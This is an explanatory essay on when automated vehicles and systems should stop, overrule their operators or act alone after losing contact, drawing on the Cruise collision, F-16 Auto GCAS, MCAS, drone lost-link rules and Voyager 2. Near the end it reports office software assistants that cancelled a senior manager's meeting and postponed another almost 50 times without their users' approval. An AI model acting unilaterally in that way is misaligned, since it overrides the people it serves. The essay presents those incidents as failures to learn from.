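Stopping after a failure is not always safe. A car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and an alert driver could often have continued to the next exit. A developer can still offer the driver control, as long as nobody's safety depends on whether she accepts. Aircraft are a harder case, because an airliner cannot stop in the air when its airspeed readings fail. The nearest equivalent to stopping would be an autopilot that could hold a safe attitude and thrust without those readings until the crew had worked out what was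 wrong.

A Cruise car's response to a failure depended on how much the car could still do. With a minor fault, it could finish its shift or its trip. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and if it lost the whole system, it stopped in its lane. This approach is sensible as long as the car correctly detects what has failed.

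### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the path of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Exponent reconstructed what happened next on Cruise's behalf.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
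| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres. |

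The first impact supports the case against short-notice takeovers. Exponent estimates that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard like a person landing in the lane, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the impact. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the impact, would probably have been too late, because drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A supervisor who first had to take control would have had even less chance. The car could have narrowly avoided her if it had begun braking as she landed.

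Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the machine in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that the car had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in the next lane, nearly five seconds before it hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might collide. He argues that some drivers would have recognised the danger and braked.

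The second movement is stronger evidence against leaving the machine to find a low-risk state by itself. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision software classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over into the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop instead. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map. The car therefore drove off to find another place to stop, with the pedestrian underneath, although her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

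Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise had commissioned the analysis, which makes this admission more credible. The car had stopped and only had to stay where it was, so no quick reaction was necessary. Koopman would have required at least a human override before it moved again. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

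Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the collision, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. The car ranked its fallbacks by the abilities it had left, but this could not help because it had lost none of the abilities it monitored, and instead its estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong. It entered a degraded state and stopped only when her body affected the rotation of the wheels. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

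He also objects to the term "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. That state doesn't have to be the one with the lowest risk available, and moving the car to reach it can be dangerous. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but it was far worse than staying put when a person was under the car.

Developers could respond by making the car stay where it is after any possible impact with a person until someone has checked. That would preserve their main claim, since a person asked to inspect a stationary car does not have to take over at short notice. But the machine would no longer have to reach a low-risk state alone, and developers would need rules for places where standing still is dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

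### What data would settle the question

The available figures don't compare the two designs. Takeover studies measure how quickly people respond to a request, while the Cruise report examines one failure in which the car made no such request. A fair comparison would include every time similar cars reached their limits on similar roads. One group of cars would ask the driver to take over, and would stop if the driver didn't respond. The other would begin the fallback at once and offer the driver control. Ideally, researchers would assign the designs at random and count injuries and near-collisions, including those in which other vehicles ran into a stopped car.

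Researchers would have to search recordings from both groups for silent failures and count them separately, because a machine won't record a failure it doesn't detect. For each one, they would have to measure the time from the first visible sign to the driver's response or to the crash. They would also have to record needless takeovers, since a design that helps drivers catch more failures by making them nervous may cause more harm than it prevents.

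Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 ends in a crash would take about 3,000 independent takeovers without a crash. In general, if no crash occurs in n independent takeovers, the crash rate is below about 3/n at that confidence level. The 1,143 takeovers that the manufacturers reported could at best show a rate below about one in 381, and only for drivers like those the manufacturers used.

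Fallbacks are also hard to judge from rare accidents. Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. If such injuries occur independently at a constant rate, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 200 million miles to slightly more than one per million. To test fallbacks, developers would also have to report how often their cars performed them and how often they went wrong.

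## Can a machine tell when to overrule its operator?

The Cruise car misclassified a collision that had already happened. A machine that overrules its operator has a harder task, because it must assess a danger that is still a few seconds away and may have to act against the operator's commands. Engineers usually simplify the task by setting a limit that the vehicle must not cross, such as a minimum distance from the ground. The machine predicts the vehicle's path and compares it with the limit. If the operator has not acted by the last moment when recovery is still possible, the machine takes over, then returns control once the danger has passed.

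Waiting gives the machine better evidence, as Inagaki noted, and leaves the operator as much time as possible to solve the problem. But a late recovery has to be abrupt, and there may be no time for a second attempt if it fails.

### A last-moment recovery for the F-16

The best-documented system of this kind is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. It is meant to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

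The Air Force first tried to prevent the crashes with warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so the systems often gave needless warnings and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed the warnings. Extra training did not prevent the crashes either.

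Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. The recovery consists of a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and scans a fan-shaped area of the ground ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each to form a simple terrain profile. The system starts the recovery if any part of the predicted path touches this profile.

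The system can wait for as long as the recovery path stays clear of the ground, even if the aircraft's current path leads into the ground.

### Why preventing a crash comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

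The ground collision avoidance system becomes inactive if a recovery might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission. In his presentation *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, Mark Skoog, NASA's manager for the project, asks for reasonable certainty that a manoeuvre will not make the situation worse. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify the sensor readings of the aircraft's attitude, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

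There are two reasons to put saving the pilot's life last. First, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that a pilot can switch the system off, and it then prevents no crashes. They interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did more than anything else to win their trust. Second, failing to save someone already in danger is morally different from killing someone who was safe.

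The drawback is that the system leaves some pilots unprotected. For example, it is not meant to prevent crashes when the landing gear is down, because flying towards the ground is normal then.

### How the designers chose the moment

The developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out when a recovery would seem too early. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues describe the result as a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery no longer seems needless and when the aircraft's best recovery would only just clear the ground.

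Earlier systems measured height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger. An aircraft 300 metres up may be safe in level flight but will hit the ground in two seconds if it is descending at 150 metres per second.

Skoog's test plan began with at least four seconds of available reaction time, the time left before a recovery would come too late. Crews then reduced it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, unless they reached their comfort limit first. According to Aviation Today (2018), the trigger comes this late because a pilot who was conscious and knew where the aircraft was would already have reacted.

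This makes the pilot's inaction much more informative than it was in the earlier calculation about silence. An alert pilot in a steep dive with less than two seconds left has almost no reason to do nothing, so inaction suggests that the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere.

Pilots also receive notice from two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. Test pilots said the marks helped them anticipate the system. However, Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

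### Aircraft saved and needless recoveries

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier count from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. It also describes a student who lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student then woke and pulled harder.

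Such counts depend on someone judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. The late trigger makes that judgement easier, but the number of crashes is better evidence. The F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years after the system was installed, according to the FAA VAIL project, which builds similar software for light aircraft.

Evidence about needless recoveries is thinner. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a test squadron pilot who recalled three in 1,000 flight hours. He also mentioned a recovery during a strafing run and said people attributed it to rising terrain.

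Lockheed Martin says pilots can override the system, but a confused pilot may push the wrong way. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Skoog on early tests in which pilots could always override the recovery. A 0.3-second override lost the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude, and the team concluded that giving pilots total override would reduce the protection.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

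Flight-envelope protection applies the same mechanism to the aircraft's limits. The flight control computers monitor quantities such as speed, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the computers resist, reduce or replace the pilot's command.

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have mostly hard limits. With all systems working, an A330 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Its control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

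A hard limit helps a pilot who needs the aircraft's maximum performance. To avoid a mountain, the pilot can pull the sidestick fully back and rely on the computers to stop just short of a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that point by feel, when feel is least reliable. But false data can put a hard limit in the wrong place and prevent the pilot from flying safely, which strengthens Billings's case for soft limits.

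In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the FAA on light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) describe a failure in which ice blocks an airspeed probe, the protection system wrongly detects an approaching stall, and the autopilot engages and pushes the nose down. They consider this both more likely and potentially more severe than a wrong command from Auto GCAS.

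### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. The ATSB traced this to one of the three units that supply air data to the flight control computers. The unit had begun to send spikes, brief false values that included very high angles of attack. To prevent a stall, the computers pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was flying normally.

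The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It lost 650 feet before recovering, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400 feet. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

The designers had provided three independent sources of data, and two of them were correct. The fault was in how the computers compared them. When one value jumped away from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when this period ended, the computers could accept it as genuine. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

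The ATSB knew of no other case of this weakness pushing the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Very few test programmes would have found it by chance. On the same evidence, the protection seems to have been very reliable, though nobody knows how many stalls it prevented in those hours.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, these engines reduced the force a pilot needed to raise the nose further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) mainly to correct this handling rather than to enforce a limit, but it could still overrule the pilot. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the same powerful surface that the autopilot had moved at Nagoya.

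MCAS worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Although the aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, MCAS used only one at a time. Each activation moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

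On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no way of knowing it existed. They faced several conflicting warnings. The captain countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed back too little. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

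Another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The override worked, but only for a crew who identified the right switches in time. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not adequately considering how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots when it assumed they would respond correctly.

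After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to stop unwanted nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The recorded data suggest that they then restored the electric trim. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

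American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. They may be right, but that doesn't excuse a design that gave one faulty sensor so much control and relied on the crew to correct the error under pressure.

The FAA's 2020 review describes three main changes to MCAS:

- The computers compare both sensors. If they disagree by more than a set amount, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight and the crew receive an indication.
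- MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

The FAA also required new training for pilots. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the accidents that developers must examine whether a safety system could cause a collision in an otherwise safe flight, as well as show that it prevents collisions.

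### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Auto GCAS | Qantas 72 | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the data | Monitors inhibit the system if data are doubtful | Three sources, but spikes passed the check | One sensor, no comparison | Two sensors compared |
| Trigger | Recovery path touches the terrain | Angle of attack seems too high | Angle of attack seems too high | Angle of attack seems too high |
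| Duration | Until clear of the ground | A brief command, repeated once | Repeated while the reading stayed high | Once per event |
| Notice | Marks on the display | Misleading alarms | None in the manuals at first | Manuals, training and a fault indication |
| Override | Available | Little effect at first | Trim and cut-out switches | Column is sufficient |

Independent sensors are useful only if the software compares them properly, as Qantas 72 shows. With two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one. The revised MCAS therefore switches itself off when they disagree, which follows the F-16's rule of doing no harm.

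This rule works well when the pilot is already flying and can manage without the function. It is less reassuring when the function switches off and leaves the pilot with a difficult job, as happened on Air France flight 447.

How long the mistakes lasted may explain more of the difference in deaths. The false commands on Qantas 72 were brief, and the aircraft had plenty of height to recover. MCAS activated repeatedly near the ground, and each activation could add to the effect of the last. Limiting the total effect of a machine's commands protects the crew even from faults nobody foresaw.

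Warning crews in advance helps but cannot be the only protection, since the Ethiopian crew flew after the warning about unwanted trim had gone out. An override is also of little help if a surprised crew can't use it in time. LeClair and colleagues would require a manual disconnect that gives the pilot immediate control, along with distinct visual and audible alerts that continue while the terrain is a threat.

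### How a rare danger produces wrong interventions

The model by Inagaki and Sheridan leaves out how often a danger is real. The following figures are illustrative and show why this matters.

Suppose that one flight in 100,000 is heading for a crash, and that a machine recognises 99% of these flights and intervenes. Of 10 million flights, 100 are heading for a crash, and the machine intervenes in 99 of them. If it also intervenes by mistake in one safe flight in 1,000, it makes about 10,000 mistaken interventions. Only about 1% of its interventions are then correct, although it classifies 99% of dangerous flights and 99.9% of safe ones correctly.

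| Mistaken interventions | Number in 10 million flights | Share of all interventions that are correct | Share of mistakes that could cause a crash before the machine does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 safe flight in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | Any share |

The last column is based on the assumption that every correct intervention prevents one crash. It shows that a machine can be wrong far more often than it is right and still save lives, as long as its mistakes are nearly harmless.

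The F-16 may be in that position. If 600 aircraft each fly 300 hours a year and the test squadron's rate of three needless recoveries per 1,000 hours applies to all of them, there are about 540 needless recoveries a year. The Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier count works out at fewer than two saves a year, so there would be roughly 300 needless recoveries for every aircraft saved. However, the squadron's rate comes from one pilot's recollection and may not fit ordinary squadrons. A brief climb with an alert pilot on board usually does little damage, but repeated nose-down trim close to the ground is much more dangerous.

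A narrow trigger helps because real dangers make up a larger share of the cases the machine has to judge. Suppose that only one flight in 100 comes within two seconds of the last possible recovery, and that this group includes all 100 real dangers. The machine then judges only 100,000 flights. If it still makes a mistake in one safe flight out of 1,000, it intervenes needlessly about 100 times instead of 10,000, and about half of its interventions are correct.

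Comparing sensors also helps. If two sensors each give a false reading on one flight in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both will be wrong on only one flight in a million. A shared cause such as ice can make simultaneous errors far more common.

### What evidence would justify more authority

LeClair and colleagues suggest judging a system by its risk ratio, which is the risk of a collision with the system divided by the risk without it. For example, if 100 crashes would have happened without the system, and it fails to prevent ten of them and causes five new ones, the ratio is 0.15. Any value below one means fewer crashes overall. The ratio counts both kinds of crash equally, but they argue that crashes the system causes should be required to be rarer than those it fails to prevent, since the people in them were not in danger before.

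For light aircraft, they propose a limit of one needless activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise over mountains. For erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, the limit is one per 100,000 hours in cruise, or one per 10,000 near airports. Their own tests lasted 61.3 hours. By the rule used earlier for takeovers, supporting the first limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours without an event, and supporting the 100,000-hour limit would take about 300,000. They therefore want developers to run many simulations with randomly varied conditions.

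Simulations can cover many more cases than flights can, but only those that the modellers think to include. A simulation without data spikes 1.2 seconds apart would not have revealed the fault on Qantas 72.

Flight tests can show that a recovery works when the threat is real. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 F-16 test flights without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below about one in 550 under similar conditions. But crews deliberately set up those recoveries, so the tests provide little evidence of how often the system would intervene needlessly in ordinary flying.

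Airlines could measure this safely by running the software without connecting it to the controls. The software would record each time it would have acted over hundreds of thousands of flights, and investigators could compare each case with what the pilots did and what followed. These trials would have to include the airports and terrain where low flying is normal. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) say the problem of needless recoveries has still not been sufficiently addressed. According to Aviation Today, Boeing and Airbus had no plans in 2018 to put automatic ground avoidance on airliners in the near future.

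Choosing between hard and soft limits requires a different experiment. Researchers would put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without telling them what would go wrong. Some crews would face a real danger while disoriented, and others a false reading in a healthy aircraft, with all the accompanying alarms. In each situation, some crews would have a hard limit and others a soft one. The results would show how many crews a hard limit saves and how many it loses, but regulators would also need to know how often each situation arises in service. If false readings were ten times as common as disoriented pilots, a hard limit would save more crews than it lost only if the share of disoriented crews it saved was more than ten times the share of the other crews it lost.

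## What should a machine do when communication fails?

A remote operator who has lost contact with her machine cannot intervene, whereas an operator who disagrees with an automatic recovery can at least resist it. The machine has to follow instructions that someone gave it earlier, often with no way to tell why the remote operator has stopped responding.

### What each side can know

When a remote operator and a machine lose the communication channel between them, engineers call it a lost link. The channel can fail in one direction or both. An operator can also stop responding while the channel still works.

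| What goes wrong | What the operator can tell | What the machine can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions fail | Her display has frozen. She can't tell a broken radio from a crash. | No messages arrive. The fault could be in its own receiver, at the ground station or in between. |
| Only the link to the machine fails | She can watch it ignore her commands. | No messages arrive, exactly as in a total loss. |
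| Only the link from the machine fails | Her display has frozen, but her commands may still work. | Commands arrive as usual, so nothing seems wrong unless her station reports the fault. |
| Messages arrive late | Her display shows the past. | Commands may suit a situation that has changed. Time stamps reveal the delay. |
| The link works but the operator does not answer | She may be busy, asleep or unaware of the question. | The link works, but nothing explains her silence. |

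Many systems send a heartbeat, a short automatic message at regular intervals, so that each side can detect a broken link within seconds. But a heartbeat from the ground computer proves only that the computer is running, not that anyone is sitting in front of it.

The machine and its operator cannot settle who is in control once the link between them has become unreliable. Suppose the machine sends a message that it is taking over. It needs an acknowledgement to confirm that the message arrived, the operator needs another to confirm that her reply arrived, and so on without end. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no number of messages solves it.

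The operator and the machine therefore need a shared rule before the link fails, usually one based on elapsed time. For example, the machine might start its own procedure after ten seconds without a message. If the operator's commands stop getting through, she can then assume after ten seconds and a small margin that the procedure has started. If she loses only her picture, the machine still receives her messages and will not start the procedure, but she can trigger it by switching off her transmitter.

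### A drone's lost-link procedure

The details differ between aircraft, but a typical procedure has these steps:

1. **Timeout.** The autopilot measures the time since the last valid message. Short gaps are common, for instance when the aircraft banks and its own body blocks the antenna, so the autopilot ignores them until they exceed a set limit.
2. **Hold.** The drone hovers or circles for a while in case the link recovers.
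3. **Climb.** Extra height clears obstacles and may restore a direct line to the ground antenna.
4. **Preset route or return.** The drone flies to its launch point, or follows a route that the operator loaded before the flight to a place where it can circle safely.
5. **End of the flight.** If the link has not returned when fuel or battery charge reaches a limit, the drone lands at a preset place or comes down where it should do the least harm.

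A short timeout causes needless returns, while a long one lets the drone continue on an outdated command. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers 600 metres in half a minute.

The designer must also decide what happens when the link comes back. If the drone immediately obeys the operator again, it may act on a command she gave before she knew where it was, or on the position in which she left a lever. If the link is intermittent, control may pass back and forth every few seconds. It is safer for the drone to continue its procedure until the operator has seen its current state and deliberately taken control. Resuming the mission automatically is also risky, because at least one drone has resumed the wrong phase of its flight after a change of control.

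Other people also need to know the procedure. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a drone that has lost its link only if they know where it will go. In the United States, a large drone can transmit transponder code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

A sound lost-link procedure can still fail if the aircraft is unable to carry it out. On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was flying a Predator B, a drone with a 20-metre wingspan, over southern Arizona. The ground control station had two almost identical consoles, according to FlightGlobal. Both had a full set of aircraft controls, but the pilot normally flew from one and a second operator worked the camera from the other.

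The first console locked up, so the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to the second. One lever on that console adjusted the camera when a camera operator was using the console and controlled the engine's fuel valve when a pilot was. The lever was in the fuel-off position. A checklist required the pilot to match the controls on the two consoles before the transfer, but he did not use it, and the transfer shut off the fuel.

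According to the factual report excerpted in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset course. Without engine power, it could not climb and kept sinking until terrain blocked the radio link. Attempts to regain contact failed, and the aircraft crashed at about 3:50 a.m., some 10 nautical miles northwest of Nogales airport.

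Nobody was hurt, but FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs* reports that the nearest house was within 300 feet of the aircraft and that air traffic controllers did not know exactly where the aircraft was. After its engine stopped, the aircraft had shut off electrical equipment to save its battery, including the transponder that made it visible to controllers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. CBP had allowed him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. According to the NTSB's accident brief, he had 3,571 hours of flying experience, but only 27 on this type. The contributing factors included repeated, unresolved console lockups, inadequate maintenance procedures at the manufacturer and poor oversight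 by CBP.

The pilot's decision to cut the link makes sense if the fault was in the console. He trusted the aircraft's own program more than controls that had just failed. But the lever was the real problem, and by cutting the link he gave up what was probably his best chance to restart the engine. The autopilot followed a procedure written for a working aircraft. It could have responded better if the procedure had first checked whether the engine was running.

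The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, five of them to the FAA. It wanted clearer warnings of critical faults such as a stopped engine, protection against accidental shutdowns, and a way to restart the engine during the lost-link procedure without a direct radio path to the ground.

### What the US rules require

The FAA's Part 107 rules keep most commercial drones within their operators' sight, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. An operator who loses the link to a drone can still see where it is going and warn people nearby. Flights beyond visual line of sight need special permission, so the FAA can examine plans for a lost link case by case.

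A proposed Part 108 would replace many of these individual permissions with general rules. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that manufacturers would have to meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, while operators would need a permit or certificate. The industry standards would therefore probably contain much of the detail on how a drone must behave without a link. The law firm calculated that an executive order required the final rule by 2 April 2026, but the FAA missed that date. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been under federal review since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December.

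The main US policy for armed drones is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2012 version had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and attack new targets by itself.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), no longer has this sentence. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time, area and other conditions consistent with what commanders and operators intended. If a weapon can't do this, it must break off the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. A weapon without a communication link can't obtain that input, so it would have to break off.

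The change matters most for drones meant to choose targets after losing their link. The 2012 rule barred semi-autonomous weapons from having this function. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with this function counts as autonomous, and senior officials must generally approve it before development and again before fielding. In effect, a ban on this function for one class of weapon has become a review requirement, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The review covers communications because the directive still lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure that designers must address (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

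The directive may soon change again. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. By late 2026, no new version seemed to be public.

### Voyager 2 and the command-loss timer

A drone's timeout lasts seconds, while a spacecraft's, called a command-loss timer, lasts days or weeks. Every valid command from Earth resets the timer. If it runs out, the spacecraft's computer responds as if the radio receiver has failed and tries the spare.

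In April 1978 this assumption was wrong. Voyager 2's timer was set to a week, and its controllers, busy with a problem on Voyager 1, had not sent a command in that time, so the spacecraft switched from its working receiver to the spare. The spare had a faulty part and could no longer follow changes in the frequency of the signal from Earth, so the controllers' commands did not get through. About 12 hours later, the computer switched back to the main receiver, which worked for a short time and then failed for good. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to run out and return the spacecraft to the spare. They then worked out which frequency the spare would accept, and have had to calculate it for their commands ever since.

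Voyager 2's timer started the trouble by treating the controllers' silence as a receiver failure, but it also rescued the spacecraft when the main receiver did fail. A longer timer would have made the false alarm less likely, but it would also have left the spacecraft unable to receive commands for longer after the real failure. Engineers later stored a reduced programme of observations on board so that Voyager 2 could still return some data if its last receiver failed.

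As another precaution, Voyager 2 was programmed to realign its antenna with Earth several times a year, whether or not it had lost contact. In July 2023, controllers accidentally sent a command that turned the antenna two degrees away from Earth, cutting off contact. The next realignment was due in October. Controllers restored contact in August by sending a command in a powerful signal, then waiting 37 hours for it to reach the spacecraft and for the reply to return.

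With delays like this, the operator can't take over in an emergency and can only set goals and limits in advance. The same is true of a delay of a few seconds on a drone's satellite link, if the danger develops faster than her messages travel.

### Ask, wait until a deadline, then act

A fixed timeout treats all decisions alike, although some can wait longer than others. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied how a program should choose its own deadline. They had built a software assistant for each member of a research group. An assistant might have to decide whether to postpone a meeting because its user was running late.

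An earlier version learned from examples when to ask its user, and acted on its own if the user didn't answer within a fixed time. It made some embarrassing mistakes. One assistant cancelled a meeting with a senior manager. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time limit ran out. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without regard for the people waiting.

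Scerri and colleagues replaced the single decision to ask or act with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. The assistant might ask its user, wait until a deadline, postpone the meeting once to gain time, ask again, and then decide by itself. The value of a strategy depends on how likely each party is to answer at each moment, how good its decision would be, and how much harm the delay causes. The assistant calculates the best sequence with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and how likely and how harmful the results of each action are.

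The step that gains time is also useful outside an office. Waiting for a person does less harm if a drone circles or a car slows down in the meantime. But postponing also causes problems, as it did for the people whose meeting moved 50 times.

### How long to wait

This hypothetical example shows how a deadline can follow from the value of each decision and the loss from waiting. A machine has asked its operator for a decision, and there is a 90% chance that she is reachable. If she is, she replies after 20 seconds on average, and until she replies, her chance of replying in the next second stays the same. Her decision would be worth 1.0 and the machine's 0.7. Each second of waiting reduces the value of either decision by 0.01.

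Let r be the chance that she is reachable, given her silence so far. In the next second, she replies with a probability of about r/20, and her reply improves the decision by 0.3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

r/20 × 0.3 > 0.01, which means while r is greater than 2/3.

At the start, r is 0.9. After t seconds without an answer, Bayes' rule gives

r = 0.9e^(−t/20) / (0.9e^(−t/20) + 0.1).

This falls to 2/3 when t = 20 × ln 4.5, or about 30 seconds. The machine should then act, because an operator who could answer would probably have done so by then, and a dead link has become more likely.

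| Deadline | Chance that she is reachable if still silent | Expected value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 90% | 0.700 |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 0.725 |
| 30 seconds | 67% | 0.740 |
| 60 seconds | 31% | 0.726 |
| 120 seconds | 2% | 0.670 |

Any deadline between 10 and 60 seconds gives nearly the same result, so a designer does not have to find the exact optimum. But waiting two minutes is worse than not asking at all.

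A heartbeat signal would help more than a finely tuned deadline. Suppose the 10% risk comes entirely from a broken link, which the machine can detect immediately. It would act at once if the link was broken, for a value of 0.7, and otherwise wait for an answer, for an average value of 0.8. The expected value would rise from 0.74 to 0.79. In this example, if the machine is certain that the operator will eventually answer, it should wait as long as necessary, because the average benefit of her reply always outweighs the loss from waiting another second.

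The best deadline depends heavily on how much harm waiting does. If the machine can halve that harm by circling or slowing down, the best deadline rises from 30 to 58 seconds. If the harm doubles, the machine should act at once. In a real emergency, the harm also tends to rise sharply at some point, for instance when a drone is about to reach a hill, and the machine must then decide before that point, whatever the average figures are.

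The operator's answer may arrive just after the deadline. If the machine has already turned for home, her instruction to continue could undo a manoeuvre that she doesn't know about. The machine should therefore treat a late answer as a new request and show her the current situation before it obeys.

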